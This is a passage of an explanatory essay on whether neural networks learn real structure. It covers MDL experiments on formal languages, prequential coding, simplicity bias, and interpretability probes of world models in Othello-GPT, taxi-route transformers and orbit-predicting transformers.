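Even if a network is biased towards some patterns over others, all of them can be real, like the patterns of Dennett's two gamblers. An elephant's skin and outline are both good evidence of an elephant, whichever a network learns first. Training also limits how far a network can learn patterns that aren't in the data, because predictions based on them raise the loss.

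This protection extends only as far as the data. Suppose a learner has seen only the digits 01 and must predict the next two. Copy continues with 01 and Flip with 10. The data favour neither, so the regularity comes entirely from the machine. Sixteen digits would have shown which guess was wrong. A network trained on billions of examples is in the same position wherever its examples run out, and the loss gives only weak protection against errors that add little to it, such as the creases in Freeborn's simulated landscape.

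Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Language Re-generation*, report what may be a case of this in language. They took GPT-2 models trained on impossible versions of English and trained them further to restore the original sentences. In the restored text, grammatically related words stood closer together than in the original, which Mohammadi and colleagues interpret as a sign of an architectural bias. The pattern is real, since English does tend to keep related words close, but the models exaggerated it, so a linguist who studied only their output would overestimate how strong this tendency is in English.

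A bias can also do harm by leading a network to learn a real pattern that is the wrong one for the task. At the hospital with the portable X-ray machine, the mark in the corner is small, sharp and always in the same place, while the shadows on the lungs are faint and vary from patient to patient. A network that learns simple local patterns first would probably learn the mark, even if the shadows predicted the diagnosis slightly better.

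## Whether training finds short descriptions of the data

Ordinary training reduces the bits needed to encode the data but doesn't count the bits needed to describe the network. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the model with the smallest total of the two. If ordinary training produced networks close to that minimum anyway, the argument that the best predictors contain structure found in the world would apply to actual networks as well as ideal ones.

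The evidence seems to conflict. Standard training misses short, exact descriptions of small artificial languages that researchers know to exist. But networks with very many parameters describe the labels of photographs in far fewer bits than a plain list of those labels would take. Much of the conflict comes from different ways of counting the bits in a network.

### A network that counts

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, used a language in which every string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab or aaabbb. A random process generates each string by repeatedly choosing either to add one a and one b, with probability 0.7, or to stop, with probability 0.3. Only the number of a's is unpredictable, because it determines every symbol after the first b, including the marker that ends the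 string. On average, the process makes 3.33 choices per string, each with an entropy of *H*(0.3) = 0.88 bits, so an ideal predictor needs 2.94 bits per string.

Lan and colleagues used the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time and carries a short list of numbers, its memory, from step to step. Gates, which are multipliers between 0 and 1, control how much of the old memory stays, how much new input enters and how much of the result affects the output. An LSTM can count if the first two kinds of gate stay fully open, each "a" adds 1 to a memory cell and each "b" subtracts 1. If one of these gates is even slightly closed, the count decays. The weighted sums that control the gates must be large to hold them at 1.

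Lan and colleagues built a network by hand to predict strings of *n* a's followed by *n* b's. It has three memory cells and several weights of 127 or 254. While it reads a's, it gives probability 0.7 to another a and 0.3 to a b. Once the b's begin, it predicts another b until it has read as many b's as a's, then predicts the end of the string, and it does this correctly for every *n*.

Lan and colleagues also trained LSTMs of the same size in the usual way, with 3,360 combinations of settings. The best one had trained on 950 strings with *n* no higher than 21. It handled every string up to *n* = 72, but at 73 it began to accept strings that were one b short. On test strings up to *n* = 1,500, it predicted 77.3% of the predictable symbols correctly. The counter in its memory drifted slightly. They had picked this network for its low loss on strings with *n* from 22 to 71, and its failures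 began just past that range.

### What a weight costs

The trained network and the hand-built one had the same training loss to three digits. Lowering the loss further doesn't lead to the exact solution, because the exact solution is not the best fit to a finite sample. Suppose 299 of the 950 training strings stopped at the first opportunity, when the expected number is 285. A network that gave stopping there a probability of 299/950 would fit the sample slightly better than one that gave it the true probability of 3/10. One trained LSTM reached a lower loss than the hand-built network, and it did worse on long strings.

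Engineers usually guard against such overfitting by adding a penalty on the weights to the loss. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of their absolute values, and the L2 penalty to the sum of their squares. For the MDL version, Lan and colleagues instead added the number of bits it takes to write the weights as fractions. A whole number with *k* binary digits takes 2*k* + 1 bits in their code, and the sign takes one more. A weight of 127, written as 127/1, takes 19 bits, while 0.743, written as 743/1000, takes 43. The L2 penalty is larger for 127, which adds 16,129 to the sum of squares, than for 0.743, which adds about 0.55.

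Under the same code, MDL does not fit the chance deviation in the sample. Writing the probability as 299/950 instead of 3/10 would save about 0.7 bits on the 950 strings but take 26 more bits to state.

Lan and colleagues then scored both networks and many slightly altered versions of each. The table gives the lowest score they found among each network and its altered versions, with both weight penalties multiplied by 0.1.

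| Objective | Around the hand-built network | Around the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Loss plus L1 | 250 | 16.7 |
| Loss plus L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| MDL | 3,920 | 5,880 |

With L1 or L2 regularization, the hand-built network scores far worse than the trained one, and some nearby networks also score better. Training that started from the hand-built network would move towards networks with smaller weights that count less well. With MDL, the hand-built network has the best (lowest) score in the area plotted.

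That last result is weaker than it looks, because the plots cover only two random directions in a space of about a hundred parameters. Almost any random step turns round weights into long fractions, which take more bits to encode, so a network with round weights would nearly always score best among such neighbours. The comparison with the trained network is better evidence, since the hand-built network's weights take about 2,000 fewer bits. As Lan and colleagues acknowledge, a network that makes mistakes could still have a better MDL score.

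### Searching for the shortest network

The MDL score is hard to minimize because it does not change smoothly with the network's weights, so training has no gradient to follow. A weight of 1/2 takes 9 bits to encode and a weight of 501/1000 takes 41, although the two are almost equal. Lan, Geyer and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021). They started with 125,000 small random networks, repeatedly compared pairs, discarded the one with the higher MDL score, and replaced it with a randomly altered copy of the other. The alterations could add or remove units and connections as well as change weights.

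For the a-b language, this search found a network with a single counting unit, which rises by 1 with each a and falls by 1 with each b. While the a's last, the network's scores for another a and for a b are in a ratio of exactly 0.7 to 0.3. The network is small enough that Lan and colleagues could prove it correct for every *n*, to within a tiny rounding error. They also proved that another network, which learned to add binary numbers from the 400 pairs of numbers up to 20, adds numbers of any length.

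The best conventionally trained network scored 99.8% on the a-b language, but a network that never predicted the end of a string would also score 99.8%, because the test strings had about 500 b's on average.

The search failed on Dyck-2, a language of correctly matched parentheses and square brackets. A network must remember which kind of bracket opened last, so counting is not enough. The researchers built a network by hand that stores this record in a single number. When a bracket opens, the network multiplies the number by 3 and adds 2 for a parenthesis or 1 for a square bracket. After "([" the number is 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. Dividing 7 by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, so a square bracket must close first, and the quotient of 2 represents the parenthesis that is still open.

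Describing this network and the training data together took 147,804 bits. The total for the best network from the search was 148,497 bits, and that network sometimes matched brackets wrongly. The search missed the shorter description even though it was looking for short ones. One possible reason is that half of such a mechanism is useless, so a search that proceeds by small improvements isn't rewarded for building part of it.

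### When the shortest network is not the exact one

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) put a copy of an exact network into the genetic algorithm's starting population for each of six languages, so the search didn't have to find one. They ran the algorithm with different penalties and checked whether the exact network survived. The table shows, for four of the languages, the percentage by which the final network's loss on test strings was above or below the theoretical best.

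| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal runs of a's and b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| Dyck-2 | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Fragment of English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

The minimum description length (MDL) objective did best on all six languages. Abudy and colleagues also used gradient descent to train networks that already solved three of the languages exactly. Every version moved away from the exact solution, though the test loss changed very little when training used no penalty. These experiments test only whether an objective preserves an exact solution, so they don't show whether training can find one.

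Abudy and colleagues conclude that MDL selects perfect solutions over approximations, but their figures for Dyck-2 don't fully support this. The network selected under MDL took 327 bits to describe, plus 2,130 to encode the training data, for a total of 2,457. In a second experiment, in which only the weights could change, the search found a network that matched the exact solution's loss. It took 490 bits, plus 2,122 for the data, for a total of 2,612, so the inexact network gives the shorter description of this sample. The exact network saves only about nine bits on the data, and at that rate MDL would favour it only if there were more than about 19 times as much data, enough to offset its extra 163 bits.

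### Short codes for large networks

The artificial-language experiments count every digit of every weight, which makes the description of almost any large network look far too long. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared several ways of counting. In their experiments, the sender and the receiver both have a set of images, and the sender has to transmit the labels. They used MNIST, with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training photographs. The table gives the lengths in thousands of bits, counting only the parameters for the two methods that send them directly.

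| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list of labels | 199 | 166 |
| Parameters at 32 bits each | 8,600 | 428,000 |
| Parameters after compression | 400 | 14,000 |
| Variational code | 22–24 | 89 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

A variational code encodes each weight only as precisely as the predictions require. The prequential code does not transmit the weights at all. Using a network that classified 93% of new photographs correctly, it compressed the CIFAR-10 labels to 27% of their original length. Transmitting a similarly accurate network's parameters in full would take over 2,500 times as many bits as the uncompressed labels.

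Prequential coding also distinguishes learning from memorizing. A network can fit random labels perfectly, but no code has more than about a one in a thousand chance of saving even eleven bits on them. Describing the network's parameters would use up whatever bits it saved on the labels. On real labels, prequential coding needs few bits because the network accurately predicts most new labels before it trains on them. Memorization can't explain this, although shortcuts such as the mark on the hospital's X-rays could.

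The prequential figures leave out the length of the training program. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) adds this length to get an upper limit on the data's Kolmogorov complexity. The program is usually short, but researchers may have chosen its design partly because it worked on these same pictures.

A prequential code, too, encodes the labels rather than the finished network. Blier and Ollivier suggested that the network's share of the code length is the prequential length minus the final network's loss on the same data, which is called the regret. For the message AAABAAAA, the prequential code took 6.17 bits and the best-fitting model took 4.35, so the regret is 1.82 bits.

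Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) made this idea precise in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. They proved that, under certain conditions, the average regret is at least as large as the average description length of the trained parameters. They measured that length by how much the outcome of training depends on the labels. If training produced the same network whatever the labels were, the parameters would take no bits to describe to someone who already had the images and the training program. One condition is that the network fits its training labels nearly perfectly. Another is that many different sets of labels could have led to the same parameters, which rules out pure memorization. Yang and colleagues could not check these conditions directly.

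Instead they trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared the regret with the generalization gap, which is a network's loss on new data minus its loss on its training data. The correlation was 0.92, compared with 0.25 for an earlier estimate of the information in the parameters. The high correlation is less impressive because the regret per image is almost a generalization gap itself. It is the average loss of partly trained networks on images new to them, minus the final network's training loss. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same subtraction to estimate how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract, and describes the method as useful but not rigorous.

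Even an accurate total would not show which patterns a network had learned. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a closely related measure and states that the measure concerns predictive compression, not the information in a network's representations.

### Why trained networks are simpler than they look

A network with many parameters can still have a short description because most of the parameters' digits don't affect the function it computes. If one in a thousand random settings of the parameters makes the network compute a particular function, a code based on these probabilities can specify that function in about ten bits (log₂ 1,000), however many parameters the network has.

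Mingard and colleagues measured how often random parameter settings produce different functions in networks that take seven binary inputs and give one binary output. These networks have 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They drew 100 million random parameter settings and estimated each function's complexity with a compression method related to the one in gzip. The probability of a function fell roughly as 1/2ᴷ, where *K* is its complexity.

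This fall in probability is offset by the number of functions with complexity *K*, which grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. If the probability of each function fell only as 1/2⁰·⁹ᴷ, functions with *K* = 100 would together be 256 times as likely as those with *K* = 20, and a learner would mostly find complicated functions that fitted its data by accident.

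To test whether this bias explains generalization, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. They trained networks with the original bias and networks with the weaker one on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors on them. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit those 64 inputs perfectly. On the other 64, the networks with the weaker bias made far more errors when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex. Widening the range also made networks generalize worse on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

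These results are good evidence that ordinary training finds fairly simple functions without an explicit penalty for complexity, but they don't show that it finds the right ones. With the stronger bias, the function that networks reached most often was usually simpler than the target, so a network can also miss a pattern by settling on a description that is too short. Mingard and colleagues studied why large networks generalize at all, not why some generalize better than others. They suggest that models such as GPT-4 probably benefit from other biases that arise during training.

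In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) looked for a training objective that directly penalizes a transformer's complexity. They proved that a suitable objective exists by showing that a transformer can run any program stored in extra tokens at the start of its input, within limits set by the transformer's size. The objective can then count the length of the program instead of the digits of the weights. As the transformer's size increases, the smallest achievable total description length approaches the best possible for any dataset, apart from a fixed number of bits.

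Shaw and colleagues also built a differentiable version of the objective, which removes the obstacle that had forced others to use genetic algorithms. On an algorithmic task, a simple solution that they constructed by hand scored well on this objective and generalized well. But standard training methods failed to find any such solution from random parameters, so the right objective was not enough, as with Dyck-2.

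### What an approximate rule leaves out

The trained LSTM that fails at *n* = 73 has learned nearly all of the pattern that matters for prediction. The process generates a string with 73 or more a's about once in 200 billion tries, so the failure adds almost nothing to the average loss. By Dennett's criterion, the network has learned a real pattern, because its counter greatly shortens the description of the data. But it has not learned the rule that extends the pattern without limit, which would still work if the data shifted to longer strings. How well a network compresses ordinary samples is therefore poor evidence of whether it has learned rules that matter only in rare cases.

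Abudy and colleagues argue that the same gap affects large language models. They think a network that can't learn a simple grammar it is able to express may approximate natural language extremely well but is unlikely to capture its underlying structure fully. They also cite studies in which language models did well on arithmetic with small numbers but often failed with large ones. Those studies tested models from 2024 or before, so they are weak evidence about newer models. Neither Abudy and colleagues nor Lan and colleagues tested their MDL objectives on transformers.

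We can't predict where a large language model will fail from the string length at which a three-cell LSTM loses count. The artificial languages had training sets of hundreds or thousands of strings, while a large language model trains on trillions of tokens and sees many more of the rare cases. The artificial languages also have exact rules, whereas nobody has an exact grammar of English to compare a model with.

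The mismatch between the objectives does apply to large models, because they also train mainly to reduce cross-entropy loss. In Abudy and colleagues' code, an exact counter for the a-b language takes 139 bits. By the MDL principle, a language model should include such a rule if it saves more than 139 bits across the training text. But over the 15 trillion tokens used for DeepSeek V3, a saving of that size would lower the loss by only about 10⁻¹¹ bits per token. Training would be unlikely to detect so small an improvement, so a large model would probably learn the exact rule only if it also helped with much more common patterns.

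## Whether networks represent the process that produced the data

Researchers test whether a network that predicts well also has a world model, which is an internal representation of the states of the process behind the data that the network uses to make its predictions. They do this by training the network on sequences from a process they already understand. If they know the true state at every step, they can look for it in the network's internal activity.

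### Reading a hidden state and changing it

Researchers train a network to predict the sequences that a process produces, without giving it the process's state directly. For example, the network might receive the moves in a board game but not the arrangement of the pieces. If the network also predicts new sequences well, it has learned more than a list of examples, but its accuracy doesn't show how it makes the predictions.

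Researchers then keep the network's parameters fixed and train a probe, a small separate model that takes the network's activity as input and tries to output the true state. If the probe works on new sequences, the activity contains enough information to recover the state. But the network may not represent the state itself. In a board game, for example, the list of moves determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the board from activity that only stored the moves. Researchers therefore use simple probes, such as linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activity, and try the same probes on untrained networks for comparison.

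Finally, the researchers change the activity until the probe reports a different state, let the network finish its calculation, and check whether the prediction fits the new state. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a representation as an internal component whose function is to drive behaviour by encoding information about something outside the system. A probe tests whether the information is present, and an intervention tests whether the network uses it. Neither test shows how the network arrives at the state or what rules it applies to that state.

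### A network that tracks a board

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so the legality of a move can depend on discs that have changed colour several times since they were placed.

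Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of moves, with one symbol for each of the 60 playable squares and no information about how the squares are arranged. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues also picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained a network without any games that began with it. That network's error rate was only 0.02%, so it can't have relied on memorized games.

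Linear probes that predicted whether a square was black, white or empty were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than the 27–29% for an untrained network. Probes with one extra nonlinear layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time on the trained network, but about a quarter of the time on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in a nonlinear form.

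Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. Suppose one number is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when their product is +1, which a linear probe cannot calculate because it only takes weighted sums. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate.

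Both groups then edited the network's activity to change the state it represented for one square. They took the network's top *N* predictions, where *N* is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing from them. The table compares the average number of errors with and without the edit, both measured against the legal moves on the altered board.

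| Change to the board | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, positions that can occur in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, positions that can't occur in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, one disc changes colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, one disc removed | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The second row is strong evidence that the network doesn't rely on a stored list of familiar situations, since no legal game contains those positions. The edits by Nanda and colleagues are another reason to think that the network uses the board. The researchers made each edit by adding a fixed direction for the square to the network's activity. Changing the same square makes different moves legal on different boards, so that direction can't simply encode a set of moves to recommend.

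Other networks give similar results. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh et al., 2023) reports that linear probes recovered the Othello board even from a single-layer transformer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested seven language models and reports up to 99% accuracy in matching their features to the board without supervision.

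### When the data leave the state uncertain

The moves of an Othello game determine the board, but most data leave some doubt about the state that produced them. When the state is uncertain, an optimal predictor needs a probability for each possible state.

Suppose someone tosses one of two coins out of sight and announces the results. Coin A lands heads 90% of the time and coin B 10% of the time. After each toss, the person switches coins with probability 0.1. Let *b* be the probability that the next toss uses coin A. The probability of heads is then 0.9*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*). If heads comes up, the probability that it came from coin A is

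*b*′ = 0.9*b* / (0.9*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*)),

and allowing for a switch gives a new *b* of 0.9*b*′ + 0.1(1 − *b*′). The calculation for tails is similar.

| Tosses so far | Probability that coin A is next | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Heads | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Heads, heads | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Heads, tails | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Tails, heads | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Coin A is more likely after one heads and after two, but the best predictions differ, so a predictor that stored only which coin is more likely would lose accuracy. Counting heads isn't enough either, since the last two rows contain the same results in a different order. The probability *b* contains everything in the past tosses that helps predict future ones. Researchers call such a distribution over hidden states a belief state. Keeping track of it reduces the number of bits needed to record the tosses. A plain record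 takes one bit per toss, while predicting from the last toss takes about 0.80 and predicting from the last two takes about 0.77.

In this example, the possible values of *b* form a fractal. *b* never falls below 0.52 after heads or rises above 0.48 after tails, which leaves a gap in the middle. The toss before that creates a smaller gap on each side, and earlier tosses create ever smaller gaps without end. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points can form a fractal there too.

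Networks seem to contain such patterns. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work on transformers trained on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three symbols. Shai and colleagues found in 2024 that these networks' activity represents the belief state linearly. Later work traced how the networks compute it. The exact method updates the previous belief after each symbol, while the transformers add up small corrections from all the earlier symbols, which produces a fractal-like set of points.

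A probe for the belief state can be misleading if the belief can be calculated from the next prediction. With the two coins, the probability of heads is 0.1 + 0.8*b*, so anyone who knows the network's prediction can calculate *b*. The same is true of Mess3, because its three symbol probabilities normally determine the three state probabilities. A more demanding test needs a process in which different states lead to the same next prediction. For example, tosses could come in groups of three, with two fair tosses followed by a copy of the first. The first toss doesn't affect the odds for the second, but it determines the third. If the first toss affects activity that the network uses only to predict the second, a probe may pick up a leftover trace of the input. If changing that activity also changes the prediction for the third toss, the network is carrying forward information about the state.

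### Places and dates in language models

Nobody knows the full process behind ordinary text, but researchers can still check whether a network represents facts about the world that should help predict the text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to find features for latitude, longitude and particular historical periods in Llama 2. This fits the argument that a map stores the distances between towns in less space than a list does.

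Success with a probe is harder to interpret here than in Othello. A linear probe with more adjustable weights than there are towns can fit almost any coordinates, including false ones, so only its results on new places are useful evidence. Even those results can overstate how precisely the probe locates towns. Suppose latitudes around the world have a standard deviation of 24 degrees, and towns within a country typically differ from the country's average by 4 degrees. A probe that identified each town's country and gave the country's average latitude would account for 1 − (4/24)² of the variation, or about 97%, without locating any town within its country. Testing the probe on countries left out of its training data, or measuring its errors within a single country, would help to rule this out.

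Interventions would be even more informative. If a language model has an internal map, editing its activity to move a town should change its answers about neighbouring towns, travel times and time zones in mutually consistent ways. If only the stated latitude changed, the edited feature would be more like a stored fact about the town than a position on a map.

### Streets that do not exist

A network's outputs can also suggest that its world model is badly wrong. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the next turn in taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route gave the origin, the destination and a series of turns such as "N" or "NW". The researchers then reconstructed the street map implied by the routes that the transformers generated.

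Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the networks' maps leniently, keeping the real intersections and adding a nonexistent street only when a route made no sense without it. Even so, all the networks' maps were incoherent, with streets running in physically impossible directions. To check whether a network with the right map could produce such results through occasional errors, they also reconstructed maps from real routes that they had deliberately corrupted. They concluded that occasional errors did not explain the networks' maps.

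*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) gives a different explanation for the errors of the network trained on random walks. An analysis of the network's activity found a highly faithful map of Manhattan, and interventions showed that the network uses this map to navigate. The errors could therefore come from the mechanisms that track the taxi's position or choose the next turn.

For example, suppose a network has a perfect map but places the taxi one block north of its actual location. It may then choose a turn that is legal at the intersection where it places the taxi but impossible at the taxi's actual intersection. To fit each such error, the reconstruction has to add a street that isn't in the network's own map. Vafa and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that the network would be an unreliable navigator, but not that it lacks a map.

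Vafa and colleagues found a similar problem in a network trained on championship Othello games. Cao and colleagues report that this network might predict a move after one sequence of moves but reject it after another that leads to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small fraction of the network's moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games were invalid. The version trained on random games did not treat identical boards differently in this way.

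Cao and colleagues infer that a network can predict legal moves almost perfectly, and probes can decode the board from it almost perfectly, while it probably relies on memorized statistics of its training games. In the original measurements, however, the championship network's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best nonlinear probes had an error rate of 9.4%. The network had trained on about 112,000 games, all played to win, instead of 20 million. When a network predicts expert play, its predictions for identical boards can also reasonably differ somewhat, since earlier moves can reveal a player's style. The high rate of invalid games is better evidence against a reliable world model, because style doesn't affect which moves are legal.

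### One board, many local rules

Even where the evidence for a world model is strong, the network may not apply the general rules of the process. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that Lin and colleagues found in 2024. If a player has just moved at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the unit shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule is often right, but it doesn't depend on who owns the discs at B4 and C4 or whether there is a disc at D4, so other parts of the network must sometimes correct it. It also covers only part of one row, whereas the rule in Othello is the same everywhere on the board.

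Singh and colleagues looked for such rules throughout the network. They tried to predict each unit's activity with a series of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, this explained over 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 units. They then chose two patterns that could make a move on a given square legal, such as a diagonal and a row, and switched off the units linked to one of them. The move's probability fell by an average of 0.057 in positions where only that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.031 in positions where only the other pattern did.

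The effects were clearer away from the centre of the board, where the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with the chosen pattern and in 0.76% of those with the other. This is good evidence that many units are specialized. But the move usually kept much of its probability, so other components must also contribute. More than half of the units in layer 5 did not fit a short rule well, and Singh and colleagues mention that other researchers have found circuits that track changes of ownership without following such rules.

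The network may have more than one way to predict the same move. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer that contained the correct board with the first that contained the correct legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often as the board filled up. The network might be using a simpler test when few squares are empty. Yet changing the board representation in late positions still changed the predictions correctly, with an average of 0.112 errors.

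These findings are compatible with the earlier probes and interventions. Changing a square on the network's internal board would have the same effect on its predictions whether the network applied hundreds of local rules to that board or one general rule to every square. The experiments therefore provide strong evidence that the network represents the board, but little evidence about the rules it uses.

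The transformer's design also favours a piecemeal solution. A person following a game updates the board after every move, and each update depends on the previous board. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT can't do this, because it would need as many layers as there are moves. It has only eight layers for up to 60 moves, so it must work out much of the board in parallel. Local rules suit this kind of calculation, though the limit on depth does not rule out a shorter method.

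The network has learned the rules less completely than its top predictions suggest. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. Even if the network divided the remaining probability ideally among the legal moves, encoding that move would take log₂(1/0.929), or about 0.11, extra bits. Learning the rules better would therefore still lower the training loss, but not by much.

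### The fractured understanding hypothesis

Freeborn counts Othello-GPT's internal board as real understanding, but he argues in his Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, published in 2026, that deep networks typically capture real regularities through a patchwork of pieces, each reliable only in part of the domain, rather than through a few general principles. Their internal variables also often differ from the natural variables of the system they model. Othello-GPT is a mild example, since it represents discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", which describes the same board in a form that suits its task.

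He gives three reasons to expect a patchwork. Large networks can express a patchwork as well as a unified solution. Training improves a network in small steps, so it may find rules that work in many cases before it finds one that works in all of them. Once the patchwork has a low loss, there is little pressure to replace it. The LSTM that counted correctly only up to 72 illustrates the last point, because the exact counter had almost the same training loss.

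Freeborn also describes a network that did find a unified solution. He trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. The training set contained 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered nearly all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest for a long time, until its accuracy on them rose sharply to almost 100%. A frequency analysis of its outputs then showed the concentrated pattern expected if the outputs depended mainly on the sum of the two numbers. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and Freeborn says that without it the network would have stayed with memorized answers. Beckmann and Queloz cite work showing that the measured complexity of such networks rises while they memorize and falls when they begin to generalize.

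This case doesn't refute the hypothesis, which is only about what networks typically do. To challenge it, researchers would have to show that ordinary training, without special pressure towards simplicity, usually produces unified solutions across many tasks. The tasks would need short general rules that the networks can carry out. Otherwise a patchwork could result from a limit of the architecture, as it may in Othello, or from an irregular target, as much of language may be.

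Retraining could help distinguish the two kinds of solution. Freeborn borrows from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis the idea that in a unified theory, evidence for one part supports the others. Suppose researchers trained Othello-GPT further on positions where it makes mistakes in one corner of the board. If it used one general rule, its play should improve in the other corners too, while a patchwork of local rules might improve only in that corner. Researchers would also have to check that the network actually uses any general rule they find. Beckmann and Queloz emphasize that language models often use several mechanisms in parallel for the same task, so a network could contain a general rule and still produce many of its answers with local ones.

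## What transformers learn from planetary orbits

Planetary orbits are a good test of what networks learn, because physicists have two accurate descriptions of them, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's gravitational force, which weakens with the square of the distance. If predicting well requires learning the structure behind the data, a network that predicts orbits very accurately should represent the force. If networks instead learn patterns specific to their training data, it might learn one that holds only for orbits like those it was trained on. If a network's design determines what it learns, networks with different designs should learn different patterns from the same orbits.

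### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each had up to ten planets and a star with 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass. The network received only the planets' positions, a week apart in half of the systems and six months apart in the others, and had to predict the next ones. The researchers divided each coordinate's range, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (1 AU is the Earth's distance from the Sun), into 7,000 bins about 0.014 AU wide, and gave each bin its own token.

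On new systems, the predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead, than if the network had repeated each planet's last position.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to predict the force on a planet. They used the eight planets of our solar system and gave the network the true force at 1% of the points. A network that had learned Newton's law should need few examples, since the force always points at the Sun and grows as the planet approaches it. But this network predicted the forces poorly. A much simpler method, which was given the true masses, positions and velocities, predicted them well from the two most similar labelled examples.

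The researchers next fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. For masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r*, the formula should be a constant times *m*₁*m*₂/*r*². Five samples of the network's predictions gave five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). The simpler method's predictions gave Newton's law every time.

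Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But each sample was 1,000 points drawn at random from one test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. If no short formula fits those predictions, the search could easily return a different poor fit for each sample. So although the formulas are good evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, they only weakly support the conclusion that the network switches between laws.

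The test is also harder than it looks, because a planet's mass affects the force on it but has almost no effect on its path. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two force values from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose distances from their common centre of mass give the ratio of their masses. The formula was still wrong, with the force proportional to *m*₁/eʳ.

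### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It examines which inputs a network treats as the same situation when it learns something new. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* explains the simplest case with a frog on a row of lily pads. The frog calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it moves, and a network learns to predict the next call. The state is the pad the frog is on. The probe has four steps:

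1. Give each pad a random label, 0 or 1, and collect 100 sequences of calls, each with the label of the pad where it ends.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples, then use it to label new sequences.
3. Repeat this for 100 sets of examples with new random labels, starting from the original network each time.
4. Compare the labels that each copy gives to pairs of new sequences. Sequences that end on the same pad should always receive the same label, while those that end on different pads should often receive different ones.

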